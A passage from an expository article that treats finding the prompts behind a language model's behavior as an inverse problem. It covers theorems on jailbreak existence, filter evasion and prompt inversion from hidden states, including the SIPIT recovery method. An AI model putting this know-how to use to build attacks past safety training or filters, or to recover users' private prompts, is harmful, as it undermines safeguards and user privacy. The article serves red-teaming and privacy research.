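# Recovering the prompts that cause a language model's behavior as an inverse problem

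## What is being asked when we ask which prompts cause a behavior?

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces more text in reply. People who test these models for safety often start with a reply nobody wanted, such as instructions for a dangerous act or a confident falsehood, and try to find the prompts that cause it. Mathematicians call this an inverse problem because it involves inferring an unknown cause, here the prompt, from an observed effect. The forward map is the function that goes the other way, from a prompt to what the model computes or outputs.

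The theory of inverse problems developed mostly around physical measurement. Siltanen (2010), in *Computational Inverse Problems*, gives the example of medical X-ray tomography, where the direct problem is to predict the X-ray images from exact knowledge of the patient's organs, and the inverse problem is to reconstruct the organs from the images. Siltanen limits the subject to problems that are harder backwards than forwards, which excludes converting a photographic positive into a negative, because a photographer can easily go either way. Almasy (2009), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, attributes the difference in difficulty to the fact that direct problems very often lose information, so solving the inverse problem means recovering something the data no longer contain. For a language model, the amount of information lost depends on the stage at which someone takes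 the measurement.

### From prompt to verdict

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) mentions a harmless behavior in which the model repeats the popular myth that veins look blue because the blood in them lacks oxygen. Suppose the model does this after a user types something about veins.

A tokenizer first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This step loses little information, because joining the tokens gives back the text. However, some tokenizers standardize spacing or unusual characters beforehand, and those original details cannot be recovered. In a deployed product, the developer's instructions (the system prompt) usually come before the user's text, and the model receives both as one sequence.

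The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer computes a vector, or long list of numbers, called the hidden state. It depends only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. Twenty tokens and 32 layers produce 640 hidden states, each with perhaps thousands of entries. The layers mix the tokens together, but this need not lose any information. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nikolaou and colleagues suggesting that two different prompts never produce the same hidden states.

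The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into next-token probabilities by dividing e^(zᵢ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i, by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the logits can't be recovered from them. The larger loss is that an observer who has only the probabilities can't see the other hidden states, which also shaped the result. Two prompts that produce similar next-token probabilities look nearly alike to this observer, even if their wording is very different. A company that sells access to a model may also show its customers only the few largest probabilities, or none.

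To write a response the model has to commit to one token, add it to the sequence and compute fresh probabilities for the next. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole response is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after excluding unlikely ones. Suhail and colleagues, for instance, keep at most five candidates per step when they generate training text. Both methods discard most of the information in the probabilities. If one prompt gives the word "oxygen" a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, greedy decoding writes "oxygen" in both cases, and a single random draw often will too. Greedy decoding gives each prompt one response, which many other prompts may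 share. Under sampling, each prompt also has many possible responses, so Suhail and colleagues call the relation between prompts and responses many-to-many. A long response can reveal more about the prompt than the probabilities for its first word do, because each new token comes from a new set of probabilities that also depends on the prompt.

Finally, a judge has to decide whether the text shows the behavior. The judge may be a person, a rule such as an exact match with a given string, or another language model. For behaviors that a string cannot capture, Li and colleagues give a second model the response and a written criterion, and use the probability it assigns to the target answer. If the verdict is a plain yes or no, this stage discards far more information than any other. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so singling one out takes about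 312 bits of information, while a yes or no supplies at most one.

Because sampling is random, a prompt x has an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behavior. This is the sum, over all responses y, of P(y | x) × J(y), where J(y) is the chance that the judge marks y as showing the behavior. A prompt that produces the myth about veins in roughly 30 runs out of 100 has an elicitation probability of about 0.3. With greedy decoding and a deterministic judge, the same prompt's elicitation probability would be exactly 0 or 1. If the judge wrongly flags one in a hundred responses that lack the behavior, a prompt that never produces the behavior has an apparent elicitation probability of 0.01.

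### Hadamard's three conditions

The usual test of whether a problem has a usable answer goes back to the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard (1865–1963). A problem is well-posed if it meets three conditions:

- Existence: for any data, there is a solution.
- Uniqueness: there is only one solution.
- Stability: small errors in the data cause only small errors in the solution.

A problem that fails any one of them is ill-posed.

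*Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) and *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) both trace the conditions to a 1902 paper by Hadamard. According to Almasy's more careful history, Hadamard required only existence and uniqueness in 1902 and stressed stability in later work, and Richard Courant was the first to set out all three conditions together. Hadamard was concerned with stability by 1911, when he lectured at Columbia University. In *Four Lectures on Mathematics* (1915), he called a problem meaningless in applications if its results are "utterly changed by an infinitesimal error in starting".

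Hadamard's example was Laplace's equation, which describes, among other things, the steady temperature in a flat plate. We measure the temperature along one edge, and how fast it changes as we move inwards, and try to calculate the temperature further in. If the measured edge temperature is off by a ripple of height 1/n, where a larger n means a finer ripple, the calculated temperature at distance y is off by a ripple of height cosh(ny)/n. With n = 20, an error of 0.05 at the edge becomes an error of about 12 million at distance 1. With n = 40, the error at the edge is half as large, but the error at distance 1 is about 3 × 10¹⁵.

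A café bill gives milder examples. If every price is a multiple of 50p, no order adds up to £5.53, so a bill for that amount must contain an error. Existence usually fails this way in a laboratory too, when noise pushes the measurement outside the range of values that the forward map can produce. Uniqueness fails when the bill is £5.50 and the menu offers coffee at £2.50, cake at £3.00, sandwiches at £4.00 and juice at £1.50, because coffee and cake add up to the same total as a sandwich and juice. This bill is correct, but the total doesn't show which items were ordered.

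The standard example of a problem that lacks stability is deblurring a photograph. Blurring barely changes large shapes but almost erases fine detail, so reversing it means amplifying the fine detail. If the blur has reduced a pattern of thin stripes to a thousandth of its strength, a program has to multiply it by a thousand, which also multiplies the camera's noise at that scale. As a result, two blurred pictures that look identical can produce quite different sharp ones. Schönlieb and Shumaylov work this out for a common type of blur and find that the errors grow most in the finest detail.

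Applying stability to prompts takes some care because the condition needs a measure of distance. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Well-posed problem* defines stability to mean that for every tolerance ε > 0 on the solution, there is a δ > 0 such that any two sets of data less than δ apart have solutions less than ε apart. It is not obvious how to measure the distance between two prompts. Counting the tokens that differ makes a paraphrase a large error and a missing "not" a small one, while comparing meanings does the reverse.

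Prompts are also discrete, which makes the formal condition too easy to meet. Any finite list of prompts with distinct exact outputs has a smallest gap between those outputs, and errors well below that gap don't change the answer. Likewise, when a computer replaces a continuous physical problem with a finite one, every linear operator becomes continuous, as Bednarski and Roith point out. A small error in the data can still make the solution worthless, and Almasy gives the usual term for such a problem, ill-conditioned. So for prompts, it matters more whether the errors that actually occur, from rounding, sampling or a mistaken judge, are large enough to change the answer than whether some sufficiently tiny error would be harmless.

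### Reconstruction, elicitation and characterization

"Which prompts cause this behavior?" has at least three readings, and the conditions apply differently to each.

An incident investigator has a harmful reply, perhaps from a screenshot in a newspaper, and wants to know what the user typed. Recovering the prompt that was actually used is called reconstruction, or prompt inversion. It is called logit inversion when the evidence consists of logits or the probabilities derived from them. There is little doubt that a solution exists, because some prompt did produce the reply. According to *Lecture note on inverse problems and reconstruction methods* (2024), researchers often take existence for granted, and a problem whose solution is unique and stable then counts as well-posed in the sense of Tikhonov. The assumption can still fail if someone edited the screenshot, or if the investigator tests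 the wrong version of the model or leaves out the system prompt. But most of the difficulty lies in uniqueness, because a user who asked outright for the harmful content and one who stumbled into it may have received the same reply.

A red-teamer, someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses before others do, wants to know whether any prompt produces a given behavior, a problem called behavior elicitation. One working prompt is enough, so the prompt only has to exist and need not be unique. Li and colleagues, who train "investigator" models to propose such prompts, state the simplest version as finding the prompt x that maximizes P(y | x) for a given target string y. Among finitely many prompts there is always a best one, but it may still elicit the target with a probability of only one in a million, so the red-teamer also has to set a minimum probability. Li and colleagues illustrate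 the lack of uniqueness with the phrase "over the lazy dog", which the model produces when asked to repeat it and also when given the first half of the familiar sentence about the fox.

An auditor who has to assure a regulator or a customer that a model is safe needs to know about all the prompts that cause a given behavior. This task, called characterization, seeks the preimage, which is the set of all prompts that the forward map sends to a given output or behavior. When outputs are random, the definition needs a threshold, such as an elicitation probability of at least 0.01. The preimage trivially meets two of Hadamard's conditions, because it always exists, although it may be empty, and it is unique. But nobody can check 10⁹⁴ prompts one by one, and a slightly different threshold or a slightly stricter judge may move many prompts in or out of the set.

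These questions are easy to confuse. Suhail and colleagues aim at "near-exact" reconstruction of prompts, but under their formal definition, prompt inversion succeeds if it finds any member of the preimage, meaning any prompt whose responses are similar enough to the one observed. That definition suits a red-teamer, but an incident investigator who relied on it could accuse a user of typing something that nobody typed. Suhail and colleagues also suggest using their method to find several prompts behind an undesirable response and then curtail them. This is closer to the auditor's question, but several prompts may be a small part of the preimage.

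Answering one of these questions sometimes helps answer another. If a red-teamer finds a single prompt that causes the behavior, that refutes an auditor's claim that the preimage is empty, but a failed search does not prove the claim, since it may have missed something. An incident investigator who recovers the original prompt has found one member of the preimage, assuming the model would respond the same way again. An auditor who somehow had the complete set could answer the red-teamer at once, but could not tell the investigator which member the user typed without also knowing how likely people are to type each one.

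### A model with four prompts

We can distinguish these quantities with a toy model in which users can type only four prompts, A, B, C and D. The prior over prompts is a probability distribution representing how plausible each prompt is before we consider the behavior. Here we can treat it as each prompt's share of everything users type.

| Prompt | Prior | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
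| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.0099 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.0001 | 0.99 |

D works best, and users almost never type it. A is common and nearly harmless.

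## Must there be a prompt that produces a given output or behavior?

In the toy model, prompt D produces the behavior 99 times out of 100, but a model need not have any such prompt. If a model answers everything with the same refusal, no prompt produces any other output. So whether Hadamard's condition of existence holds depends on the model. Several groups have tried to prove what a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can and cannot output. Their theorems differ in what counts as an input and in how precise the computer's arithmetic is assumed to be, so every output has an input according to one theorem, while most outputs have none according to another.

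### When the input can be any list of vectors

A map is surjective if it reaches every possible output from some input. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) ask whether trained networks are surjective. A network can't be surjective for every setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, because it gives the same output every time if they are all zero. They therefore call an architecture "almost always surjective" if, for all parameter settings outside a set of zero volume, the network reaches every output, except perhaps a set of outputs that also has zero volume. A set of zero volume is like a line on a sheet of paper, which has zero area and which a dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting. Because training involves much randomness, Jiang and Haghtalab consider it exceedingly unlikely to end on one of the exceptional parameter settings,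 whatever the data or training method, including safety training.

Their main result concerns pre-layer normalization, which most modern transformers use. Layer normalization (LN) rescales a vector to a standard size, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. With both in place, a layer f turns the vector x into

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Because LN(x) is bounded and f is continuous, f(LN(x)) can't be longer than some fixed length M. So g moves every vector by at most M, which makes g surjective. In one dimension, for example, g(x) stays within M of x, so it takes arbitrarily large positive and negative values. Since g is continuous, it also takes every value in between.

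In more dimensions, hitting a target y means solving x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side has length at most M + ‖y‖, where ‖y‖ is the length of y, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, every continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and here that point solves the equation.

The proof works for any continuous f, so this design has no exceptional parameter settings. It also works for a whole sequence of vectors, and a stack of surjective layers is itself surjective, so for any chosen sequence of final hidden states, some sequence of input vectors produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that without the residual connection, neither attention, which mixes information between positions, nor the simple two-layer networks that transformers use alongside attention are almost always surjective.

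They tested the idea on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. Their program adjusted one input vector at a time until the final hidden state at that position gave the right word. It succeeded on all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token.

Someone typing a prompt can't choose arbitrary input vectors. A language model looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token, so a typed token selects one of perhaps 50,000 points in a continuous space. Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems assume direct control of the input embeddings and do not directly apply to attacks that use prompts. People can feed any vectors they like to a model they have downloaded, but not to one they use through a chat service.

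The GPT-2 test also differs from ordinary text generation in that the program chose a new input vector for each output word, whereas a model writing a reply has to continue from what it has already written. Jiang and Haghtalab's Theorem B.3 covers a model that continues from its own output. The model receives any number of freely chosen vectors, produces a vector b₁, takes b₁ as its next input and produces b₂. Each layer moves a vector by a limited amount, so b₂ always lies within some fixed distance of b₁. No input produces a pair of vectors further apart than this, so the two-step map is never surjective.

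The theorem still concerns continuous vectors, not typed tokens. In its setup, the raw vector b₁ also goes back into the model, while a real language model picks a token and takes in that token's embedding, which may lie far from b₁. So the theorem shows that surjectivity can disappear when a model continues from its own output, but it doesn't settle which texts a typed prompt can produce. The result seems to depend on how many free choices the attacker gets. For a robot controller that receives a new observation before each action, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that almost any sequence of actions has some sequence of observations that causes it, even though the controller also takes in its own past actions.

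### Counting prompts and strings

For typed prompts, counting gives a limit that holds for every model. If the vocabulary has |V| tokens, there are |V|^m prompts of m tokens, and greedy decoding gives each of them one response. There are |V|^n strings of n tokens, so if n is greater than m, the prompts can produce at most a fraction |V|^(m−n) of those strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 20-token prompts can produce at most one in 50,000 of the 21-token strings, and at most one in about 10⁴⁷ of the 30-token strings.

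This counting argument doesn't identify which strings have no prompt. Nearly all strings of 30 tokens are gibberish, so every sensible one might still have a prompt of 20 tokens. The argument also rules out no strings when the prompt is at least as long as the target. A user can often make a model output a text by asking it to repeat the text, which takes a prompt slightly longer than the target. As Jiang and Haghtalab point out, an attacker who does this gets only what they already knew.

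Experiments with very short targets agree with the count. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) uses control theory, the study of how to steer a system into a desired state, to study which single tokens a model can be prompted to write after a passage from Wikipedia. In over 97% of cases, adding ten tokens or fewer made the model produce the token that came next in the original text. In some cases, four tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely continuations into the most likely one. An output's low probability under ordinary conditions is therefore poor evidence that no prompt can produce it.

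Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, extend the counting to soft prompts, which are lists of vectors that need not correspond to any tokens. They call a string accessible if some soft prompt makes the model write it under greedy decoding, and if rounding the prompt doesn't change the result. Their central assumption is finite precision: the model can't distinguish two inputs whose entries round to the same values. It follows that soft prompts can produce at most

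(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different strings, where:

- m is the number of vectors in the prompt;
- d is the number of entries in each vector;
- r is the largest size an entry can have, so that every entry lies between −r and r;
- ε is the rounding step, the smallest difference between entries that the model registers.

An entry can take at most 1 + 2r/ε distinguishable values, and the prompt has dm entries. Apart from its larger alphabet, this is the same argument as for typed prompts. Comparing the bound with the |V|^n strings of length n shows that some strings become inaccessible once

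n > m × d × ln(1 + 2r/ε) / ln|V|

The limit on output length thus grows linearly with the length of the prompt. Beyond that limit, each additional output token divides the largest possible share of accessible strings by |V|. For Pythia-160M, a small open model, Meyer and colleagues give d = 768, r ≈ 63.6, ε = 1/1024 and |V| = 50,304, which puts the limit at about 836 output tokens for each vector in the prompt.

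A method called cramming measures how much text a soft prompt can encode. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts between one and five vectors until the model reproduces a target text exactly or the optimization runs out of steps. The targets were excerpts from books and strings of random tokens. For each number of vectors, the success rate stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the length at which half the attempts succeeded grew almost linearly with the number of vectors (R² = 0.999 for books and 0.995 for random tokens). This length was greater for books than for random tokens, probably because the model can already predict part of a natural text.

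The measured lengths were well below the bound. Across seven models, the bound was 7.8 to 20.4 times the measured slope for books. For Pythia-160M the factor was 9.2, so each vector held about 90 tokens rather than the 836 allowed by the bound. Meyer and colleagues then accounted for hidden states filling only part of the available space and for some tokens occupying larger regions of it than others, which reduced the factor to between 4.6 and 10.8. They describe the bound in their abstract as tight to within a factor of less than 10, which holds for five of the seven models after these refinements. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the search, because the optimization may fail to find a soft prompt that exists.

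Meyer and colleagues also argue that a transformer can produce only finitely many strings, even with prompts of unlimited length. This requires a stronger assumption, roughly that the model can't distinguish two prompts of any length if they contain nearly the same mixture of vectors. To support this, they trained models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain length. That fits the theory, but models trained only on short strings might fail on long ones for other reasons.

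These limits don't contradict Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem. With exact arithmetic, a single vector has infinitely many possible values, so no counting argument can show that some string lacks an input. Rounding leaves a finite number of values, and a finite number of prompts can't produce an unlimited number of strings. Rounding also makes the network's function jump between values, so the fixed-point proof, which needs continuity, no longer applies. The GPT-2 test used as many input vectors as output words, and in that case Meyer and colleagues' bound doesn't rule out any output either. A person who can only type has far less freedom than someone who can choose the vectors, because in the counting argument each typed token can account for at most one output token, compared with up to 836 for a vector in Pythia-160M.

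### From exact strings to behaviors

A red-teamer usually wants a behavior rather than an exact string. A behavior is a large set of responses, all those that the judge would mark as showing it. For example, there are thousands of ways to write the false claim that blood in the veins is blue because it lacks oxygen, and a prompt only has to produce one of them. Under greedy decoding, the behavior has no prompt only if all |V|^m prompts of m tokens give responses outside the set. Whether that happens depends on how the model was trained, so counting prompts and responses is little help in settling it.

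Sampling seems to make existence trivial. The softmax function never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every finite string has a positive probability after every prompt. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) notes accordingly that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability. But a string of 50 tokens that each have a probability of one in a million will turn up once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts. (If the developer excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, the probability may really be zero.)

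The useful question is whether any prompt's elicitation probability reaches a chosen threshold τ. In the toy model, the preimage shrinks as τ rises:

| Threshold τ | Prompts in the preimage |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D |
| 0.001 | B, C, D |
| 0.1 | C, D |
| 0.9 | D |
| 0.995 | none |

A solution exists as long as τ is no higher than the elicitation probability of the best prompt, here 0.99. Whether a model meets the existence condition therefore depends on the tester's choice of τ. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, define a successful attack in this way and suggest a very small threshold, because an attacker who can try again needs only about 1/τ attempts on average. By contrast, *Taming AI Bots* calls a model controllable only if every meaningful sentence has an input that produces it with a probability close to 1. A useful τ must be higher than the judge's false-alarm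 rate, because otherwise every prompt appears to be in the preimage.

The counting argument applies again if an exact string must reach a minimum probability. Meyer and colleagues point out that a string that is inaccessible under greedy decoding can't have a probability above 50% under sampling, since each of its tokens would then have to be the most probable one. More generally, a prompt can give a probability of τ or more to at most 1/τ strings of any given length. At τ = 0.01, prompts of m tokens therefore reach at most 100 × |V|^m such strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that factor of 100 is smaller than the factor of 50,000 gained by adding one token to the prompt. No such limit applies to a behavior, because the small probabilities of many strings can add up to a large one.

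### Can training remove every prompt for a behavior?

Developers train models to make bad behavior rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, making it rare is not enough to remove the prompts that cause it. They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and consider the expected score of the model's next sentence after a given prompt. The assumptions are these:

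- The model's probabilities for whole texts are a mixture, P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, of a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊. The weight α may be tiny but is greater than zero.
- After any prompt whatsoever, the expected score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text written by P₋, each new sentence is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, and the logarithm of the ratio exceeds some β > 0 on average.

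For every tolerance δ > 0, there is then a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + δ. Its length in sentences need not exceed about

(log(1/α) + log(1/δ) + log 4) / β

If every sentence scores either −1 or +1, and γ = −0.9 and δ = 0.1, such a prompt has an elicitation probability above 0.9.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Before any prompt, the odds that the bad component is generating the text are α to 1 − α. A prompt s multiplies these odds by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If the prompt consists of sentences typical of P₋, each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β or more on average. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the number of sentences, so even a very small α makes the required prompt only a little longer. For the LLaMA family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If log(1/α) = 18, the bad component has a weight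 of about one in 66 million, but with β = 5 and δ = 0.1 the formula gives a prompt of only five sentences.

In this theory, some common defenses only lengthen the prompt needed to produce a behavior. If the developer generates several responses and releases the best one, the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of responses. Under some further assumptions, adding a system prompt before the user's prompt makes the required length grow in proportion to the length of the system prompt.

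The theorem's relevance to real models depends on the assumption that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt while keeping a fixed weight. A positive probability of bad behavior is not enough, although Wolf and colleagues summarize the theorem as covering any behavior that the model has a "finite probability" of showing. For example, a model could ignore its prompt and write each sentence independently, with a refusal 999 times out of 1,000 and something harmful otherwise. Harmful sentences would have a positive probability, but no prompt would make them more likely. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because a long run of mostly harmful sentences becomes ever less probable as it gets longer, so a component that keeps writing them can't have a fixed weight α. In this theory, a model is vulnerable because bad text in the prompt makes further bad text more likely.

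Real models show this tendency. Wolf and colleagues had no way to extract the components of a model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used its output as prompts for the original. The original's responses shifted towards those of the bad copy. Their fitted curve put the change at about three sentences, close to what they observed. The model's default system prompt delayed it by about one sentence. The behaviors were fairly mild, such as a lack of agreeableness. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, also used further training to suppress a behavior and then tried to bring it back by putting examples of it in the prompt. A formula based on Bayes' rule accurately predicted when the behavior would return.

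Su and colleagues object that earlier theory treats language models as generators of single sentences, so they model longer responses. They divide a prompt into a concept (such as the harmful subject) and a query (the wording around it), and let the attacker change only the query. They conclude that an attacker is likely to succeed unless training has concentrated the model's responses in an extremely safe region. But they assume that harmful responses remain possible after training, and that changing the query can shift the response probabilities towards harm by a given amount. With the second assumption, they take for granted much of the attacker's power, whose existence is in question. Their experiments suggest that training can at least reduce that power. A modified training objective lowered the average success rate of a range of attacks from 42% to 37% on HarmBench, a standard collection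 of harmful requests.

All these theorems describe the model alone, but a developer can add a filter that blocks some prompts or responses. The forward map then includes the filter, and a behavior that some prompts produced before may no longer have any prompt that produces it. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that for any blocking policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it if prompts can be arbitrarily long. The argument can apply only to policies that let some prompts through, since no prompt can evade a policy that blocks everything. Real systems also limit prompt length, and the proof doesn't show how to find the evading prompt or estimate its length.

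## Do a model's internal states determine the prompt, and how precisely must they be known?

When an investigator wants to reconstruct a prompt that somebody actually typed, the existence of a solution is rarely in doubt, but its uniqueness and stability can be. Both are most likely to hold when the investigator has the model's hidden states, because the model computes these before the steps that discard most of the information.

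Someone who only reads a chatbot's replies never sees its hidden states, but some systems run the first few layers on the user's device and send the resulting vectors to a server, which runs the remaining layers. Others store hidden states so they can reuse a document without processing it again. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) point out in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that engineers often treat these vectors as a privacy barrier because they assume nobody can turn them back into words.

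Hidden states help only with reconstruction, because a red-teamer or an auditor starts from a behavior and has no hidden state to invert.

### Why two prompts almost never share a hidden state

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, no two different prompts that fit in a transformer's context window produce the same final hidden state at the last position. This is surprising because layer normalization gives almost the same result for a vector and for twice that vector, and attention blends many vectors into one.

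The theorem uses the fact that there are only finitely many prompts. The prompts are like a thousand grains of sand hanging in a room while a distant lamp casts their shadows on a wall. The shadows correspond to the hidden states, and the direction of the light corresponds to the model's parameter values. The wall has one dimension fewer than the room, so countless points in the room share each shadow. But two grains share a shadow only if the light travels exactly along the line between them, and almost every direction avoids all of these lines.

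The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Write r(s; θ) for the last hidden state that a model with parameters θ computes from s, and consider

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The two prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. Nikolaou and colleagues first show that h is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Each part of the network has this property, including the exponentials in attention and the smooth activation functions that modern models use, and combining such functions preserves it. (They looked up 18 open model families and found an analytic activation function in all of them.)

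A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. So if at least one setting of the parameters separates s and s′, they collide for almost no settings. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can switch off everything except the embeddings, and the last states then differ. If they differ only earlier, we can set one attention head to copy information from the first position where they differ to the last position. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and a finite union of zero-volume sets has zero volume, a random initialization avoids every collision with probability one.

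If the parameters start at random values, the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. This map is also real-analytic, and it is locally reversible outside a set of zero volume. It therefore can't send a region with positive volume into the zero-volume set of parameters where collisions occur. The proof covers step sizes between 0 and 1 and any choice of training batches.

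Actual training differs from this idealization. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to every layer and to a wider class of optimizers, but excludes clipped gradients and low-precision updates, both of which are common. A more basic gap is that computers store each parameter with limited precision, so the possible settings form a finite grid, which itself has zero volume. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out collisions in a real model. It does suggest that a collision would be a coincidence unless someone built it in, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

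*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how a small change to the proof extends it from hidden states to next-token probabilities.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models on 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code. They compared the last-position states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and counted two states as a collision if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other. They found no collisions in any layer of any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

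A random sample rarely contains nearly identical prompts, so they also ran a harsher test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, appended each vocabulary token in turn to each prompt, and compared the resulting states. Again, no states collided. They report over 343 billion comparisons per model. That figure fits Gemma3-1B, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs of continuations for each of the ten prompts, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary gives only about 1.3 billion per prompt.

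Another test shows that a hidden state reveals more about the prompt than the next word does. Nikolaou and colleagues put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the same request to complete the sentence about the quick brown fox. The next word was "dog" every time, so it couldn't be used to identify the passage. The last-layer states still differed by at least 3.5 in Mistral-7B and 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B.

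These tests cover a tiny share of the roughly 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens, so they can't establish that none of the others collide. That claim depends on the theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic. The searches are more useful for estimating how far apart the internal states of different prompts usually are.

### Reading the prompt off the states

Even when only one prompt fits the data, we still need a way to find it. Nikolaou and colleagues' method, SIPIT, requires a copy of the model and the hidden state at every position in one layer.

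Because later tokens never affect earlier states, the first state depends only on the first token. SIPIT feeds candidate tokens to the model one at a time until one reproduces the observed state, and that token must be the right one. It then keeps that token fixed and searches for the second in the same way, continuing to the end of the prompt. A prompt of T tokens takes at most T × |V| trials, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this is about a million trials, which is manageable, while trying every possible 20-token prompt would be infeasible.

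To save time, SIPIT ranks the tokens in the vocabulary instead of trying them in random order. It treats the unknown token's embedding as a vector it can adjust freely, moves this vector in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and first tries the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest to it.

The test on GPT-2 Small used 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random tokens. SIPIT recovered every token of every prompt, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. An older gradient method, designed to find prompts that work well rather than the original ones, recovered none. In a further test with 100-token prompts, SIPIT again made no errors and recovered random tokens somewhat faster than natural text.

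Słowikowski and Majewski ran the published SIPIT code on 100 ten-token prompts from web pages. It recovered all of them exactly, at 0.65 seconds per token. Their own variant chooses each token only after it has finished adjusting the vector. It recovered 66.9% of prompts with its standard settings, and 97.5% when they doubled the number of steps and let it check 10,000 candidates per position instead of 2,000. Most of its mistakes therefore occurred because the search stopped near the right token without reaching it. The missed token was usually a common function word whose embedding has many close neighbors.

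They also found that such mistakes are easy to detect. When the recovered tokens are right, running the model on them reproduces the observed states almost perfectly. The mismatch jumps at the first wrong token, and by the end of the prompt the accumulated mismatch is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct recovery. An investigator can therefore check an answer without knowing the original prompt. The same check should also show whether they are using the wrong version of the model, because in that case no token would fit.

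### When only the last state is available

The injectivity theorem concerns only the hidden state at the last position, while SIPIT needs the states at all positions. Nikolaou and colleagues say that recovery from the final state is possible in principle, but leave an efficient algorithm for it to future work. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, misses this difference and describes SIPIT as reconstructing the prompt from the last token's state.

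SIPIT can't check a prompt token by token when only the last state is known. The first token affects that state only in combination with all the later ones, so a guess about it can't be confirmed until the rest of the prompt is filled in.

One alternative is to train a second network to map last states back to prompts. Bell trained a decoder with 57 million parameters on 500,000 examples from GPT-2. Given one state per prompt, it got 7.8% of the tokens right and never recovered a whole prompt. A similar decoder that received the states at all 32 positions recovered 94% of prompts exactly.

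Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, found the same weakness in a Llama model with about a billion parameters. Decoders that saw only the last position's final state recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts, 11.2% at 64 tokens and 5.3% at 512. The vector's size alone doesn't explain this low recovery, because when Badger trained networks specifically to regenerate their input from a single vector, the best of them recovered about 92% of the tokens in 512-token texts.

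Badger concludes that language models' final states contain relatively little information about the input, whereas Nikolaou and colleagues call the same states lossless. They mean different things by information. Badger accepts that the states will almost certainly all differ on any finite collection of texts, but calls a model invertible only if somebody can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computing (about 24 hours on a modern chip). A decoder might fail within this budget because it needs more computing, or because the states of different prompts differ by amounts too small for it to use.

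### Half the margin

The margin m of a set of prompts is the smallest distance between the representations of any two of them:

m = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖, over all s ≠ s′ in the set

Here F(s) is the hidden state for prompt s. If F is injective, the margin of a finite set of prompts is positive, so prompts easily meet Hadamard's formal stability condition. It is more useful to ask how large the margin is compared with the errors that actually occur.

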